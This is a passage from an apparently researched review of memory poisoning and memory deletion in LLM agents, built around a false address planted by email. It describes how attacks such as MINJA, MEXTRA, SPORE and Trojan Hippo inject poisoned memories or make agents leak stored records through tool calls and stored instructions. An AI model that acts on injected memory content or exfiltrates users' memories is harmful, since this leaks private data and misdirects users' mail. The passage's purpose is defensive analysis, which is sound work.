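The researchers used more than 400,000 interactions from an assistant run by China Mobile, a telecom company. To test security, they added 1,000 dangerous texts, including hate, violence and sexual content, from a public dataset. FSFM deleted all 1,000, compared with none for a system that never deletes anything.

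This experiment doesn't show that FSFM removes poisoned memories. The texts were openly harmful, and the result depends on FSFM classifying them as dangerous before it decides what to forget. The false address would count at most as sensitive, since that category includes addresses and phone numbers. FSFM kept 54% of sensitive entries in the test on one province and 53% in the test on all 31, and its score doesn't distinguish false addresses from real ones.

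The published weights don't guarantee that FSFM deletes dangerous content first, either. A dangerous entry with top marks for quality and business value scores 1.2 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 1.1, ignoring relevance over time. A harmless entry with one point on each scores 0.7, so FSFM would delete the harmless one first. Elsewhere, the paper adds the −10 penalty for danger without a weight, which would solve this problem, but its reported experiments use the weighted version.

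FSFM also renews entries when the agent uses them. In the paper's illustration, a valuable memory recovers to a retention probability of 85% to 95% after each use, so poison that the agent uses often would last longer. In achieving its security result, FSFM also lost about 30% of the entries that the researchers had labeled important, even though it kept nearly all of the low-quality ones.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) comes closer to a direct test, because its defense combines trust scores with decay and cleanup of old entries. In its first experiment, the trust filter considered 23 candidate entries and accepted none. The memory stayed empty, so the experiment could not show whether decay or cleanup would have worked.

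*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups the proposed defenses according to whether they act when the agent writes a memory, reads it or acts on it. Expiry acts between writing and reading, so it fits none of these groups. Wang and colleagues say future memory systems should include retention policies designed with attackers in mind. Researchers could test expiry directly by giving the entries in a benchmark such as *MemoryDojo* realistic dates, running each attack with expiry limits of 7, 30 and 365 days, and repeating the runs with renewal switched on.

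### Deleting what the agent derived from an entry

Once someone has found the false address, the assistant must delete it everywhere. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted secret codes in conversations and then deleted the original records. The code could still be recovered from a summary in about 20% of cases, which was no better than deleting nothing from the summary. Rewriting the summary from cleaned text, dropping the affected part or replacing the code with a redaction mark each reduced this to zero. The researchers used 50 conversations and checked only for exact codes. Their test suits an email address, which is also an exact string, but would miss poison that a summary had reworded.

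In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) found that language models with persistent memory failed to delete information even when they claimed to have forgotten it. Removing only the messages that match a deletion request doesn't solve this, because later messages depend on earlier ones. Ohrimenko's system, DellM, records these dependencies in a provenance graph and uses it to decide what else to remove.

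*Forget the Lineage* (2026) proposes encrypting each memory with a key that depends on the keys of the memories it came from, so destroying one key also makes everything derived from that memory unreadable. In the paper's test, an attacker who held every file and the current keys recovered all 35 planted secrets after ordinary deletion, 22 when each entry had a separate key, and none when the keys were linked.

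Such thorough deletion can destroy a lot of good memory. A system that reads earlier summaries when it summarizes each session may base one entry on more than a hundred turns of conversation. In that case, forgetting 1% of the turns erased 74.8% of the derived memories. An employer who deleted everything that one suspicious email might have influenced could lose most of what the assistant had learned.

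Replay avoids some of this loss. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) describes a system that returns the agent to a checkpoint from before the unwanted input and reruns the rest of the session without it. This used up to nine times fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than a full restart. *Selective Revocation and Replay Post Compromise Recovery of Explicit Persisted State* proposes a similar method for hacked agents, but someone must identify the suspicious entries before the system can revoke them.

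Tests of complete systems give very different results depending on what counts as success. In the MemSecBench tests, Chen and colleagues gave poisoned agents a general request to repair their memory, without naming the poison. The agents removed or neutralized the poison in 86.3% of cases, but they kept all the required good memories in only 62.5% and did both in 56.1%. With the same memory system, A-MEM, the rate of doing both was 93% for one combination of agent and model and 21% for another.

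*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, with 135 forget requests in 50 long dialogues. To pass, a system must have stored the information, then remove it, keep unrelated memories and remain able to learn similar facts. It must also resist attempts to extract the information, for example through role play or indirect questions. None of the six memory systems tested passed more than 1.5% of requests, and most passed none.

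For poisoning, whether the assistant still uses a deleted entry matters more than whether someone can extract it. A deleted false address does no harm if the assistant doesn't use it to send mail, even if a determined questioner could still extract it. For privacy, the colleague may care whether the address can be extracted at all. An agent can therefore be safe from a poisoned entry and still fail to honor a request for erasure.

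### Finding poison takes records

Suppose the false address expires after 30 days. The assistant uses it on day 10 to send interview notes, and on day 40 the colleague asks why they never arrived. If the system deleted the entry without keeping a record of it, the best evidence of the attack is gone, and the employer can't easily tell which email planted the address, what else that email changed or who else received a similar one.

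*memorywire* shows how useful such records can be. Its developers built a benchmark that plants 30 poisoned entries of five kinds in a memory, runs a cleanup procedure and scores the result:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{2 \times E \times K}{E + K} \times F$$

Here $E$ measures how much of the poison is gone, $K$ how much useful memory remains, and $F$ how well the memory resists the poison's return. Doing nothing and wiping the entire memory both score zero.

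The best of seven procedures deleted every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64. Content detectors from OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, which look for signs such as injected commands and leaked secrets, scored 0.036. Deleting by source, like the source rules for writing, would also remove genuine addresses learned by email. Even the best procedure failed when a trusted memory contained both the poison and a true fact. *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review.

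*SMSR* (2026) supports the same conclusion by proving that a filter that works only at retrieval and has no provenance cannot give a meaningful guarantee against an attacker who adapts to it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that trust based on provenance resisted poisoning better than trust based on content, which attackers could earn simply by sounding confident.

Undoing an attack requires keeping even more records. *ChronoMem* (2026) records every change in an append-only log and saves complete snapshots of the memory. A user can then ask in ordinary language to go back to an earlier state. Kumiho, another design, described in the survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), keeps every revision permanently and tags the active ones. Normal retrieval skips outdated revisions unless they are explicitly requested.

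These histories could restore the colleague's real address, but they also keep the poison, as well as personal data that storage limitation would have the employer delete. The protection then depends on applying the tags at every retrieval. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) suggests adding a guardrail that checks whether each returned record is still valid before it reaches the agent.

A history can also give false confidence. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that rollback completeness is measured only over the derived entries investigators have discovered, so a report of 100% removal might miss a copy. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists as an open question whether a system can remove poisoned memory without making its history impossible to audit.

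### Legal duties to keep logs

The law sometimes requires records too. Article 26(6) of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. An assistant that only handles email would probably not be high-risk, but one that screens job applicants generally would be. An employer using the screening assistant could not delete those logs after 30 days just because the assistant's memory expires then.

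Courts can also suspend deletion. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. The duty to preserve new logs ended that September. The order did not require OpenAI to keep using the deleted chats in ChatGPT, and OpenAI said it held the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

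### Logs the agent cannot load

That separation suggests a partial remedy. An employer could let entries expire quickly from the assistant's memory and keep a separate audit log that the assistant can neither read nor change. Poison in the log would not harm the assistant, because the assistant could not retrieve it.

For each entry, the log could hold only an identifier, the time, the type of source, a pointer to the original email and the identifiers of any entries derived from it. This would be enough to trace the false address while the email is still in the mailbox. This design resembles the AEPD's advice on logs for shared components. To restore the real address, the employer would also need to keep earlier versions of contacts for a limited time.

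The log has to be kept longer than the memory entries. If entries expire after 30 days and the employer usually notices a misdirected email within 60 days, a 90-day log would cover most attacks, while a 30-day log would often be deleted before anyone checked it.

The assistant needs a way to recognize the false address so that it doesn't learn it again from the old email, which may mean keeping one record even longer. The system could store a hash, a short code computed from the address, and refuse any new entry that produces the same code. This keeps the address out of the agent's context, but the hash may still count as personal data, and the check fails if the attacker registers a different address.

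A separate log has its own risks because it shows who wrote to whom and when. An employer could use it to monitor employees, and an intruder could learn a great deal from it. Limiting access to the log and deleting it after a set time reduce those risks, but an attack discovered after the deletion will be as hard to trace as if the log had never existed.

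## Does a smaller memory limit the damage?

A smaller memory holds fewer secrets for a hijacked agent to leak, which reduces the loss from a poisoning attack. But it also holds fewer legitimate records to compete with the poisoned ones at retrieval, which can make the attack more likely to succeed.

Only the second effect applies in the contract example, because the contract is not in the memory. An older memory entry may contain the colleague's real address, and deleting that entry would leave nothing in the memory to contradict the false address.

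### Extracting an agent's memories

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced MEXTRA, an attack that makes an agent reveal what it has stored. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users and retrieves similar past requests as examples for each new request. The attacker asks the agent to repeat those examples in a form that fits its normal work, such as typing them into a shop's search box.

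The researchers attacked a health-records agent and a shopping agent, both running on GPT-4o with 200 stored requests. Thirty automatically generated prompts extracted 50 different requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The researchers then repeated the attack on smaller and larger memories.

| Stored requests | Health agent: extracted | Health agent: share of store | Shopping agent: extracted | Shopping agent: share of store |
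|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 | 62% | 18 | 36% |
| 100 | 43 | 43% | 24 | 24% |
| 200 | 50 | 25% | 26 | 13% |
| 500 | 59 | 12% | 34 | 7% |

Cutting the store by 90%, from 500 requests to 50, reduces the leak by only about 47% in both agents. Each prompt can reveal at most the three or four requests the system retrieves for it, so in a large store the number of prompts limits the leak more than the number of records does. These counts would understate the benefit of deletion if it removed the most sensitive records first.

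Giving each user a separate memory would stop MEXTRA, because the attacker's prompts would retrieve only the attacker's own records. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SPORE, an attack that gets around this separation with a malicious tool. When the victim's agent calls the tool for an ordinary task, the tool's replies lead the agent to retrieve memories and send them back in further calls. Separate memories don't prevent this because the agent works for the victim and is authorized to read the victim's memory.

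In a test on an agent running on GPT-5-mini with 200 stored medical records, the SPORE attack extracted 80% of the records when the user's requests called the tool 200 times, and 47% when only 20 requests did. In another version, the user's requests called the tool only once, but the attack stored an instruction in long-term memory that restarted the extraction in later sessions. This version extracted 76.5% of the records over 200 ordinary requests. It also extracted 34.0% of the test data on Dify and 29.5% on Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents.

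Store size should matter more against an attack this thorough, because an attacker who can take 80% of whatever the agent remembers would get about half as much from half the records. This is an extrapolation, since Gao and colleagues did not vary the size of the store. They recommend restricting each tool to the records it is authorized to use, which is closer to purpose limitation than to a smaller memory.

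### Trimming what the agent sends to tools

An organization can also leave the memory as it is and limit what the agent passes on. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, present software that checks each tool call before it leaves the agent and removes or generalizes personal details that the tool doesn't need. They measure the exposure with a privacy cost:

$$PC = \sum_{j} S_j \times E \times N_j$$

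For each sensitive item $j$ in the call, $S_j$ is its sensitivity from 1 to 4, and $N_j$ is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't. $E$ depends on who runs the tool and ranges from 0.2 for software on the user's device to 1.0 for an outside company with no data agreement.

For example, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist's office, and the agent sends the weather service the name and full address of a cancer center. The name counts for 4, the street address for 3 and the ZIP code for 3, a total of 10. Replacing all of it with "New York, NY" reduces the total to zero, and the forecast still works.

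In a test of 20 everyday requests on three models from 2024, between 81% and 88% of tool calls contained unnecessary sensitive data. Telling the models to protect privacy lowered this to between 36% and 76%. On 307 calls from live models, the ToolMinimize software reduced measured privacy exposure by 81% to 92%. In a separate check, 16 of 20 tasks still worked from start to finish. The other four were map requests that failed because the software had removed a needed address. The exposure measure includes only data the software detects, and its basic version detected less than half of direct identifiers such as email addresses.

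Li and Xu exclude prompt injection from their scope, and the contract example shows why their method would not stop a poisoned agent. An email tool needs a recipient and an attachment, so the attacker's address and the contract both count as necessary. ToolMinimize could remove an irrelevant remark about the colleague's health from the message, but the message would still go to the attacker.

A malicious tool is a harder case, because its developer also writes the description of which data the tool needs. ToolMinimize flags descriptions that mark every field as necessary, but Li and Xu did not test it against an attack like SPORE.

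### Secrets the agent has not received yet

Deleting memories cannot protect information that the user hasn't disclosed yet. The Trojan Hippo attack stays dormant until the user mentions a subject such as tax, then leaks that message. *MemoryDojo* describes an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference might leak every invoice from then on.

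The total loss therefore has two parts:

$$\text{records lost} = e \times n + d \times t$$

Here $n$ is the number of stored records, $e$ the share that the attacker extracts, $d$ the number of new records the agent handles each month and $t$ the number of months the poison stays active. Suppose the attacker does as well as MEXTRA did against the health agent, and the agent sends ten invoices a month. With 200 stored records and poison that stays active for six months, the loss is 50 + 60 = 110 records. Deleting half the stored records reduces the loss only to 43 + 60 = 103, while removing the poison after one month reduces it to 50 + 10 = 60.

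For an assistant in daily use, finding the poison early may be worth more than storing less data that could be stolen. The balance would be different for an agent with a large archive and little new activity. Information-flow control could stop both kinds of leak without deleting anything, provided it covers every tool that can send data out.

### Honest records in a health agent's memory

The clearest evidence for the second effect comes from a January 2026 experiment in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. The researchers repeated the MINJA attack, in which an ordinary user makes an agent answer questions about one patient with another patient's data. They suspected that the success rates originally reported depended on a nearly empty memory, which a working hospital system would not have.

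In the first test, the agent had no stored records. The attacker sent two poisoned requests, and the system could retrieve up to three records for the next user's question. In the second test, the agent had six legitimate records before the attack. Four were general health questions, and two were correctly answered questions about the targeted patient.

| Model | Attack success, empty memory | Attack success, six honest records |
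|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.94% | 0% |

The legitimate records seem to have worked differently on the two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the system retrieved poisoned records much less often. It ranked records by how few single-character edits would turn their question into the new one, and a legitimate question about the same patient needed fewer edits than a poisoned one with extra text. With Llama, the system still retrieved poisoned records almost every time, but the model followed the correct examples instead.

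This very small test used one pair of patients and one question, with 50 wordings of the attack. The number of completed tests is unclear, because 6.67% is not a possible share of 50 (it could be two out of 30). For Llama, the memory also kept requests from earlier attacks, so the two conditions differed in more than the six records. Both models date from 2024. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size may not carry over to current agents.

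### Fifty unrelated conversations

*MemoryDojo* tested a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, with a much longer history. It repeated the mixed-domain runs, 124 per memory system, after loading memory with about 50 harmless conversations unrelated to the agent's tasks, such as a request for documentary recommendations. Each table cell gives the result without the added history, then with it.

| Memory system | Later tasks with poison retrieved | Objective carried out once retrieved | Runs affected at least once |
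|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 11.8% → 12.3% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 20.8% → 29.0% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 25.7% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 16.9% → 13.3% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 11.3% → 12.0% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

The added history lowered retrieval of the poison in every system. But an attack like the one on the contract only has to succeed once, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 45% of the Memora runs.

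In A-MEM and Memora, once the poison was in the agent's context, unrelated history had little effect on how likely the agent was to carry out the attacker's objective. The health agent's honest records gave more protection because they showed the model how to correctly answer a question about the same patient.

### Three slots and two poisoned entries

A worked example shows how relevance and volume differ. Suppose the assistant retrieves three entries per request, and its memory contains two poisoned entries and $h$ honest ones. If all entries match the request equally well and the system picks three at random, the chance that at least one is poisoned is:

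$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - \frac{\binom{h}{3}}{\binom{h+2}{3}}$$

With ten honest entries and two poisoned ones, there are 220 ways to pick three of the 12 entries, and 120 of those contain only honest ones. The chance of retrieving at least one poisoned entry is therefore 100/220, or about 45%.

Real systems rank entries by how well they match the request, rather than picking at random. If the honest entries all match better than the poisoned ones, they fill the slots first. If the poisoned entries match better, they always take two of the three slots.

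| Honest entries | Equal match: chance of any poison | Equal match: chance of both poisoned entries | Honest entries match better: poisoned entries retrieved | Poison matches better: poisoned entries retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 45% | 5% | 0 | 2 |
| 50 | 11% | 0.2% | 0 | 2 |

Three legitimate entries that match the query better than the poisoned entry give more protection than 50 that match only as well as it does. If the poisoned entry is the best match, no number of legitimate entries will keep it from being retrieved.

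The health experiment also had two poisoned requests and three slots, with six honest records. Random selection would have retrieved at least one poisoned request 64% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate that the paper attributes to retrieval was lower, at about 27%. This is consistent with the honest records protecting the agent through their relevance as well as their number.

*MemoryDojo* also tests poison inserted halfway through trajectories that stay within one kind of work, when the memory already holds records of similar tasks. Compared with poison in the first session, retrieval fell in all five systems, from 72% to 30% in Letta but only from 72% to 66% in Mem0. In Mem0, the agent carried out the objective in a larger share of later tasks, 25% instead of 21%. Related records therefore do not guarantee protection, although the tasks that followed the poison also differed between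 the two tests.

### Can the attacker overcome the competition?

An attacker who tunes the poison can often get it retrieved ahead of honest records. Zang and colleagues optimized theirs against a practice store of honest memories on the expected subject, without seeing the victim's memory. Across 12 combinations of agent and memory system, their attack succeeded end to end 19.1 percentage points more often than the strongest earlier one, although the practice store was only one part of the method. In *MAFIA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that MINJA lost its retrieval slots as thousands of honest records accumulated, while a better-placed attack still succeeded up to 90.7% of the time.

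Repetition alone is less reliable. In the health experiment, doubling the number of poisoned requests from two to four made no significant difference, because the extra requests matched the user's question no better than the first two. *MemVenom* (2026), an attack on the memories of web agents, needed only a few well-matched entries, while entries inserted at random had almost no effect. Repetition can work if the copies match many subjects, as in the Zombie Agents experiments, where they filled nearly half of the retrieval slots.

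An attacker doesn't have to tune a false email address to get it retrieved, because any entry with a colleague's name and an email address matches a request to email that colleague. An entry with the real address matches too, so an assistant that retrieves three entries would probably see both and could ask which is right. If the entry with the real address has been removed, the assistant would see only the false one and have no reason to ask.

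Some defenses depend on the number of honest records. *SMSR* retrieves a large pool of entries and runs the model several times, each time with a random sample from the pool, so ranking first doesn't help a poisoned entry. With one poisoned entry in a pool of 20, it guarantees that the attack succeeds at most 10.4% of the time. That figure matches a majority vote over five runs that each draw five entries, where the poisoned entry has a 25% chance of appearing in any one run and must appear in at least three. If an employer trimmed the store to ten honest entries and one poisoned one, the same calculation would raise the limit to about 42%.

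### Storing less or loading less

Loading fewer entries per request can also reduce exposure, and it leaves the honest records in the store. In the health experiment, raising the number of retrieved records from three to ten increased attack success from 6% to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 27% on Llama. The memory held exactly ten records, six honest and four poisoned, so the system retrieved all of them and the honest records no longer kept poisoned ones from being retrieved. Attack success on GPT-4o-mini was still lower than the 62% measured with an empty memory, perhaps because the honest records gave the model correct examples.

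Retrieving fewer records at a time also limits theft. When Gao and colleagues raised the number of records per retrieval from two to six, the share of the memory that SPORE stole under frequent tool calls grew from about 60% to 90.5%.

However, a very low limit helps the attacker if the poisoned records rank first. Wang and colleagues planted five poisoned records and found that attack success rose with the number of slots up to five, then fell as extra slots brought in clean records. SPORE's stored instruction also became less effective when the system retrieved six records instead of five, because the other records drew attention away from it. In the contract example, an assistant that loads only the best match might see the false address but not the real one.

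Attacks that spread a falsehood over several entries need more than one slot. In the *MemPoison* benchmark, attack success against undefended agents rose most steeply at about two slots, when the fragments could first appear together. So no single limit is best against every attack.

### Deletions that would help the attacker

Deletion is most counterproductive when it removes genuine records about the attacker's target and leaves unverified ones. For the health agent, this would mean deleting the two correctly answered questions about the targeted patient. A privacy officer could have good reasons to delete them, because they contain health data and the hospital's database already holds the answers. For the email assistant, it would mean deleting a contact the employee confirmed last year while keeping an address from last week's email.

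Removing duplicates can have the same effect if it is applied unevenly. Suppose three correct notes give the colleague's real address and two differently worded notes give the false one. If the correct notes match better, they fill all three slots. But if a cleanup merges the correct notes into one and misses the false duplicates, both false notes get in. Merging both sets would be better, but one false note would still get in alongside the correct one.

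Old passwords, medical details from finished tasks and former clients' records are safer to delete, because they are valuable to a thief but would rarely be retrieved in place of a false address. The case for deleting unrelated chats is weaker, since they lowered retrieval of poison in *MemoryDojo*. But keeping private conversations for this purpose would give an extraction attack more to steal, and tuned poison would often be retrieved anyway.

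Legitimate entries in an agent's memory can compete with poisoned ones for retrieval. An employer can get most of this benefit from a short list of confirmed facts, such as the addresses of regular contacts and the names of approved vendors. These entries match the requests an attacker is likely to target, and most reveal little if they leak. A deletion rule could exempt each entry while the employee still works with that person or company.

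## What does an agent lose when it remembers less?

Every limit on memory also removes or blocks entries that the agent could have used. An agent uses memory to recall facts about its user, continue long projects, and reuse methods that worked before. Du's examples are a scheduler that should not have to ask for a birthday twice, a coding assistant that remembers that an interface is unreliable, and a support agent that has learned from hundreds of returns who qualifies for an express replacement.

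A limit on what an agent stores can preserve one of these uses and prevent another. For example, a rule against storing outside content lets the agent remember the employee's preferences but not a colleague's new address, even when the address is genuine.

### How an average hides a lost ability

LongMemEval, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether a chat assistant can answer questions about earlier conversations. It has 500 questions, each with its own history of roughly 115,000 tokens. Some can be answered with a single fact. Others require the assistant to combine several sessions, work out when something happened, use the latest version of a fact that changed, or say that the history doesn't contain the answer. According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), published scores for memory systems range from 68% to 85%.

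Only 56 of the 500 questions concern something the assistant said. An assistant that stored only its user's messages could fail all 56 and still score 89%. In the Trojan Hippo experiments, the user-message rule did the most damage to the assistant's ability to recall its own statements.

Every LongMemEval answer is a fact that someone stated explicitly, so the benchmark doesn't show whether an agent can act on what it remembers. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 701 tasks that run over several sessions. In the shopping tasks, the agent buys six products one at a time, and later products must be compatible with earlier ones, such as a stand that fits a television. In the travel tasks, new people join a trip one after another, with requests such as having dinner with an earlier traveler on the second day. In the web search tasks, each session adds a condition that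 the answer must meet. The math and physics tasks follow long derivations from research papers.

*MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) identifies a different use of memory for each of these tasks. Shopping requires recalling exact product details, travel requires keeping track of preferences, web search requires combining earlier findings, and the derivations require reusing procedures.

The table shows results for the same small OpenAI model with four kinds of memory. For shopping and travel, it shows partial progress because the agent completed almost none of those tasks.

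| Task | Full history in context | Extracted facts (Mem0) | Keyword search (BM25) | Graph search (GraphRAG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (150 tasks): purchases correct | 58% | 45% | 56% | 52% |
| Travel (270): constraints satisfied | 52% | 24% | 45% | 51% |
| Web search (221): tasks solved | 6% | 24% | 28% | 4% |
| Math (40): tasks solved | 21% | 18% | 18% | 23% |
| Physics (20): tasks solved | 50% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
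| Average success rate over the five domains | 16% | 13% | 17% | 17% |

Keyword search and graph search have the same average, but the agent solved 28% of the web search tasks with keyword search and only 4% with graph search. Higher scores in physics and math made up the difference for graph search. The average also gives the 20 physics tasks as much weight as the 270 travel tasks. The best setup, which searched by meaning, averaged 20% despite scoring 0% on both shopping and travel. Its average would be about 10% if every task counted equally.

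All 13 setups in this comparison had some access to earlier sessions, so the results don't measure what an agent loses by having no memory. Such an agent would mostly have to guess, because He and colleagues designed the later steps to depend on earlier ones.

A weak model can make memory look less valuable than it is. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reran the travel tasks with a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the agent satisfied between 2.6% and 4.0% of the constraints, whichever kind of memory it used. A developer who tested only with that model might conclude that the choice of memory doesn't matter.

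### Loading less and storing less

*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of memory on LongMemEval, using Qwen3-30B. The model answered 22.2% of the questions correctly with the conversation history in its context, and 78.0% when the history stayed outside the context and the system retrieved only the ten most relevant messages. Six systems that store summaries, notes or extracted facts scored between 46.4% and 64.0%.

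To find out why, Zhou and colleagues bypassed the search step and checked whether each memory store held the necessary facts. Some systems had lost those facts when writing to memory, and others had stored them but failed to find them.

In a similar test, *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) reports a score of 56.0% with about 2,700 tokens of selected history per question, compared with 50.6% with about 103,000 tokens of full history. On a longer version of the benchmark, the scores were 42.8% with selected history and 12.2% with full history.

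These results favor loading less, not storing less. In the best setup of Zhou and colleagues, the complete history stays in the store.

*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) comes closer to testing a retention limit, because one of its setups gave the model only recent conversation. In that setup, three of the four models answered 8% to 16% of LongMemEval questions, compared with 42% to 45% under a hybrid selection method. The fourth, a Mistral model, scored higher with recent conversation alone (66.4%) than with the hybrid method (57.6%). The same limit can therefore affect models very differently.

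Compression seems to damage an agent's work logs more than it damages chats. A chat contains small talk that a summary can drop, but a log may record an error code or a table value only once. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,496 questions about logs from agents that browse the web, write code, query databases and do other work. With the model Qwen3-32B, accuracy was 52% with the full log and 21% with facts extracted by Mem0. The researchers' own system, which stores a graph of causes and effects and can also search by keyword, reached 57%. GPT 5.2, a stronger model, scored 72% with the full log.

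Agents that remembered less did worse on tasks as well as on questions. When Mem0 replaced the full log, success rates fell from 47.5% to 30.0% in a text adventure game and from 23.5% to 15.6% on database tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also used a simulated grid world to measure where information is lost. The model answered 46% of questions when given exactly the log entries it needed, 29% when given only what A-Mem had stored from those entries, and 24% when A-Mem also had to find the right notes. Most of A-Mem's loss therefore occurred during writing, and better search could not recover it.

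### Deleting experience that misleads the agent

Keeping less can also improve an agent's work. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that store finished tasks with their solutions and retrieve similar ones as examples. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agents tended to copy the stored solution, including its mistakes. If the faulty copy then entered memory, it could cause errors in later tasks. The MINJA attack exploits the same tendency to copy.

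The researchers compared storing everything with storing only the tasks that passed a check. In the coarse check, a language model judged the result. In the strict check, which stood in for a careful human reviewer, the software compared the result with the known correct answer.

They also tested two deletion rules. One removed records that the agent had seldom retrieved in a recent period. The other removed records that had led to poor results on average, provided the agent had retrieved them often enough to judge:

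$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \Phi_j \le \beta$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the agent retrieved the record, $\Phi_j$ is the agent's score on the task it performed at the $j$th retrieval, and $\beta$ is a threshold. The table gives each agent's success rate, with the final number of records in brackets. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini.

| What the memory keeps | Health records agent | Driving agent | Network security agent |
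|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of examples | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Tasks that pass the coarse check | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| The same, with both deletion rules | 29.5% (377) | 35.6% (372) | 53.8% (160) |
| Tasks that pass the strict check | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
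| The same, with both deletion rules | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

With the strict check, the health records agent improved after losing three quarters of its records, and the other two agents changed little. With the coarse check, the same deletion rules made all three agents worse. Deletion therefore helps when the system can reliably tell good records from bad ones. Few agents have an answer key, although a coding agent's software tests are similar. FSFM, which relied on importance scores, also deleted important entries.

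A check on results may still miss a poisoned memory. If the assistant sends the contract to a false address and sees no error message, the task appears to have succeeded, and the memory containing that address gets a good score.

### Keeping what changes a decision

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) describes mathematically what an agent can safely forget. It draws on rate-distortion theory, which studies how much quality a message must lose when it is compressed to a given size. The loss for an image is the difference between the compressed copy and the original, while the paper defines the loss for agent memory as how much worse the agent's decisions get.

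Suppose the agent receives a request $q$ after a history $h$. Each action $a$ has a value between 0 and 1, and $\Delta_q(h,a)$ is the difference between the best action's value and that of $a$. The agent has a fixed number of memory slots and must act on the request and one slot, without seeing the full history. A set $C$ of possible histories can share a slot with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when a single action is good enough for all of them:

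$$\min_{a}\ \max_{h \in C}\ \Delta_q(h,a) \le \varepsilon$$

In an invented example, an assistant might forget whether its user is vegetarian or vegan. For a restaurant booking, a vegan restaurant might be worth 0.90 to a vegan and 0.85 to a vegetarian, whose best option is worth 0.90. The loss is at most 0.05, so with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the assistant can forget the difference. For a pizza order, a vegetarian might lose 0.40 with a vegan pizza, and a vegan might lose 0.90 with a cheese pizza. No choice keeps the loss below 0.40 for both, so the assistant must remember the difference.

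Whether a fact is safe to forget depends on the request. The theory considers one request at a time, but a memory store has to serve requests that nobody has made yet. Even when all the values are known, it is NP-complete to decide whether a given number of slots is enough, so no known method is fast on every large case.

The paper's system, DeMem, separates histories only when the data show that they require different answers. It scored 91.1% with GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, another benchmark of questions about long conversations. Using the full history scored 68.1%, and the best competing system scored 88.8%.

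This is also mainly evidence for loading less memory, because the slots limit what the agent can use when it answers and the paper presents DeMem as a complement to richer stores. The principle would not keep out the false address either, since that entry directly changes where the assistant sends the contract.

### How much personal detail one request needs

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much a user can remove from a prompt before the answer gets worse. For each personal detail, their software can keep it, replace it with something vaguer (such as "a city in the U.S." for New York) or remove it. It looks for the most private version that still works:

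$$\max_{a}\ \text{Priv}(\tau(x;a)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Util}\big(R(F(\tau(x;a)))\big) \ge \gamma$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ the list of choices, $\tau(x;a)$ the edited prompt and $F$ the language model. The step $R$ puts the real details back into the answer, and $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable quality. The software first finds the details that it can neither remove nor blur without making the answer unacceptable. It then starts from the most heavily edited prompt and restores details step by step until the answer's quality reaches $\gamma$.

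On 315 real prompts, GPT-5 still gave acceptable answers with 85.7% of the details removed and another 8.6% made vaguer. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, only 19.3% of the details could be removed. For GPT-4.1, 98.0% could be removed from medical and legal exam questions, but this test used only questions that all nine tested models could answer reliably.

When asked to decide in one pass what to remove, models usually disclosed more than the search had found necessary, often because they made a detail vaguer when they could have removed it.

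A memory system has a harder job because it must choose what to store before the request exists, when there is no answer to test. Placeholders could still help an agent. The model could work with a label for the colleague, and ordinary software could fill in the address when the email is sent. This would keep the address out of the model's context, but if the software's contact list held the false address, the contract would still go to the attacker.

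### Deciding in advance what to forget

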